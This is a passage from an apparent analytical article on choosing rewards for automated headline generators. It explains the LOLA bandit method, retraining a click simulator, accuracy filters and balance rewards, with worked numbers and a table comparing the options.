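2. Count each prediction as *N* imaginary showings with *pN* clicks. Ye and colleagues tried several values of *N* on separate tests and chose 1,000, so a predicted rate of 2% counts as 20 clicks.
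3. Calculate two optimistic estimates for each headline, where *c* is its real clicks, *n* its real showings and *t* the number of showings of all headlines so far:

*U*₁ = *c*/*n* + α√(log *t* / *n*)

*U*₂ = (*c* + *pN*)/(*n* + *N*) + α√(log *t* / (*n* + *N*))

4. Keep the smaller of the two estimates for each headline, and show the next reader the headline for which this number is highest.
5. Record whether the reader clicked, and repeat from step 3.

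In these formulas, α is a tuning constant that the team set at 0.08. The square-root term is a bonus for uncertainty, which gives little-tested headlines a chance and shrinks as they are shown more.

Suppose the simulator predicts a click rate of 2% for headline A and 1% for headline B. After 1,000 showings each, A has 8 clicks and B has 15.

| Headline | *U*₁, live clicks only | *U*₂, with prediction | Smaller |
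|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.50% | 1.89% | 1.50% |
| B | 2.20% | 1.74% | 1.74% |

LOLA shows B next. If it used only *U*₂, it would still show A, because the wrong prediction would continue to count. Taking the smaller estimate stops LOLA from continuing to show a headline just because its prediction was too high. Optimizing against a simulator makes this kind of overprediction the most common error.

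LOLA gives less protection to headlines that the simulator underrates. Suppose a plain headline has a true click rate of 2% but a predicted rate of 0.5%, while its only rival has a true rate of 1% but a predicted rate of 1.5%. If clicks arrive at their expected rates, the plain headline gets almost no traffic until the rival has been shown about 8,500 times, more than twice the average for an Upworthy headline. Ye and colleagues consider underrating less of a risk because only one headline in a test is the best. But if a simulator consistently underrates sober headlines, LOLA may rarely test them fairly.

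In the simulations, with 50 showings per headline, LOLA did about as well as the simulator alone and collected 8.7% more clicks than a conventional A/B test. With 1,000 showings, it collected 5.0% more clicks than the simulator alone and 5.1% more than the A/B test. Ye and colleagues suggest that publishers could add model-written headlines to the test, or measure time spent instead of clicks. Time spent is also an imperfect measure of value. Immorlica and colleagues give the example of "moreish" videos that people keep watching after they have stopped benefiting.

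### Retraining on the generator's own headlines

LOLA corrects its estimates for one article's headlines but does not update the simulator during the test, so the simulator can repeat the same mistake on the next article. To correct the simulator, a publisher could test a random sample of the generator's drafts, add the results to the training data and retrain the simulator. The publisher should then restart the generator from an earlier checkpoint, because continuing from the current one would preserve what it had learned from the simulator's old errors.

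The main constraint is the number of readers rather than computing power, since Jung and An's count-trained model took 78 minutes to train. Suppose the generator's headlines develop a pattern that lowers the click rate from 1.00% to 0.88%, about the effect of phrasing a headline as a question. Detecting that drop takes about 100,000 showings with the pattern and 100,000 without, or 28 headlines of each kind at Upworthy's average traffic.

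When Jung and An doubled the training data from half the archive to all of it, one model's pair accuracy rose only from 84.5% to 86.5%. Testing the generator's own drafts would probably improve the simulator more than testing additional human headlines, because the drafts are the text it has to score. Some of these tests should split traffic equally, because LOLA shows weak headlines so rarely that their click rates are too noisy to be much use for training.

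Even perfect retraining would leave the reward for effective clickbait in place.

### Separate rewards for accuracy and balance

A publisher can add a second reward for accuracy, as Baidu and Xiaohongshu did with faithfulness. If the two rewards are combined in a weighted sum, however, a false detail still raises the total when it adds more to the click term than it takes from the accuracy term. A filter that rejects every draft with a detected false claim prevents this, but it becomes less reliable as the number of drafts grows.

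Suppose 2% of drafts contain a false claim, the simulator always ranks these drafts first, and the filter misses one false claim in ten.

| Drafts per article | False headline wins, no filter | False headline wins, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28% | 3% |
| 100 | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 | Nearly always | 86% |

Better filters help, and so does trying fewer drafts. Live testing has this second advantage, which a publisher can copy with a simulator by limiting the number of drafts.

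Accuracy checks do not measure whether readers found an article worthwhile. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could approximate quality-based ranking by occasionally collecting feedback from users. For headlines, a site might ask some readers whether the article matched its headline. Detecting a fall in satisfaction from 80% to 75% takes about 1,100 answers for each version. If 1% of readers click and one in 20 of those who click answer, each version must be shown about 2.2 million times. A site could use this feedback to evaluate a generator over many articles, but it is too scarce to reward individual headlines.

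Balance is harder to turn into a reward because readers want different things. In *News Customization with AI*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025) built a news app that let users adjust features such as an article's complexity or amount of opinion, while the news event stayed the same. Preferences varied widely, and a significant fraction of users wanted politically aligned news. A balance reward based on readers' choices could therefore give some of them slanted headlines. Editors would have to set the standard themselves and accept that it may reduce clicks.

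### The options compared

A simulated reward is safer for readers while the generator is learning, but real clicks protect better against the simulator's mistakes. The mixed designs get some of both benefits, but none prevents clickbait or false claims without a separate check. The table assumes the publisher uses each reward to choose the headlines it shows to all readers or to train the generator that writes them.

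| Reward | Main errors | Speed of correction | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked simulator, frozen | The model's own biases, which may not match what people say or do | None without a live test | Readers after launch |
| Click-trained simulator, frozen | Wrong click predictions, plus clickbait that really wins clicks | None without a live test | Readers after launch |
| Live clicks | Effective clickbait and chance results | Hundreds of showings per headline to beat a simulator's choice; about 100,000 per version to detect a small harmful habit | Readers in tests, then all readers if clickbait wins |
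| LOLA | Effective clickbait, plus good headlines that the simulator underrates | During the test for overrated headlines, much slower for underrated ones | Readers in tests, though fewer of them see weak headlines |
| Simulator retrained on fresh tests | Effective clickbait, plus new cues that appear between rounds | One round of testing, from days to months depending on traffic | Readers in tests, and all readers between rounds |
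| Any of these with an accuracy filter | False claims that the filter misses, and accurate headlines that still disappoint | Depends on how often people audit the filter | Readers, and the people whom a false headline describes |
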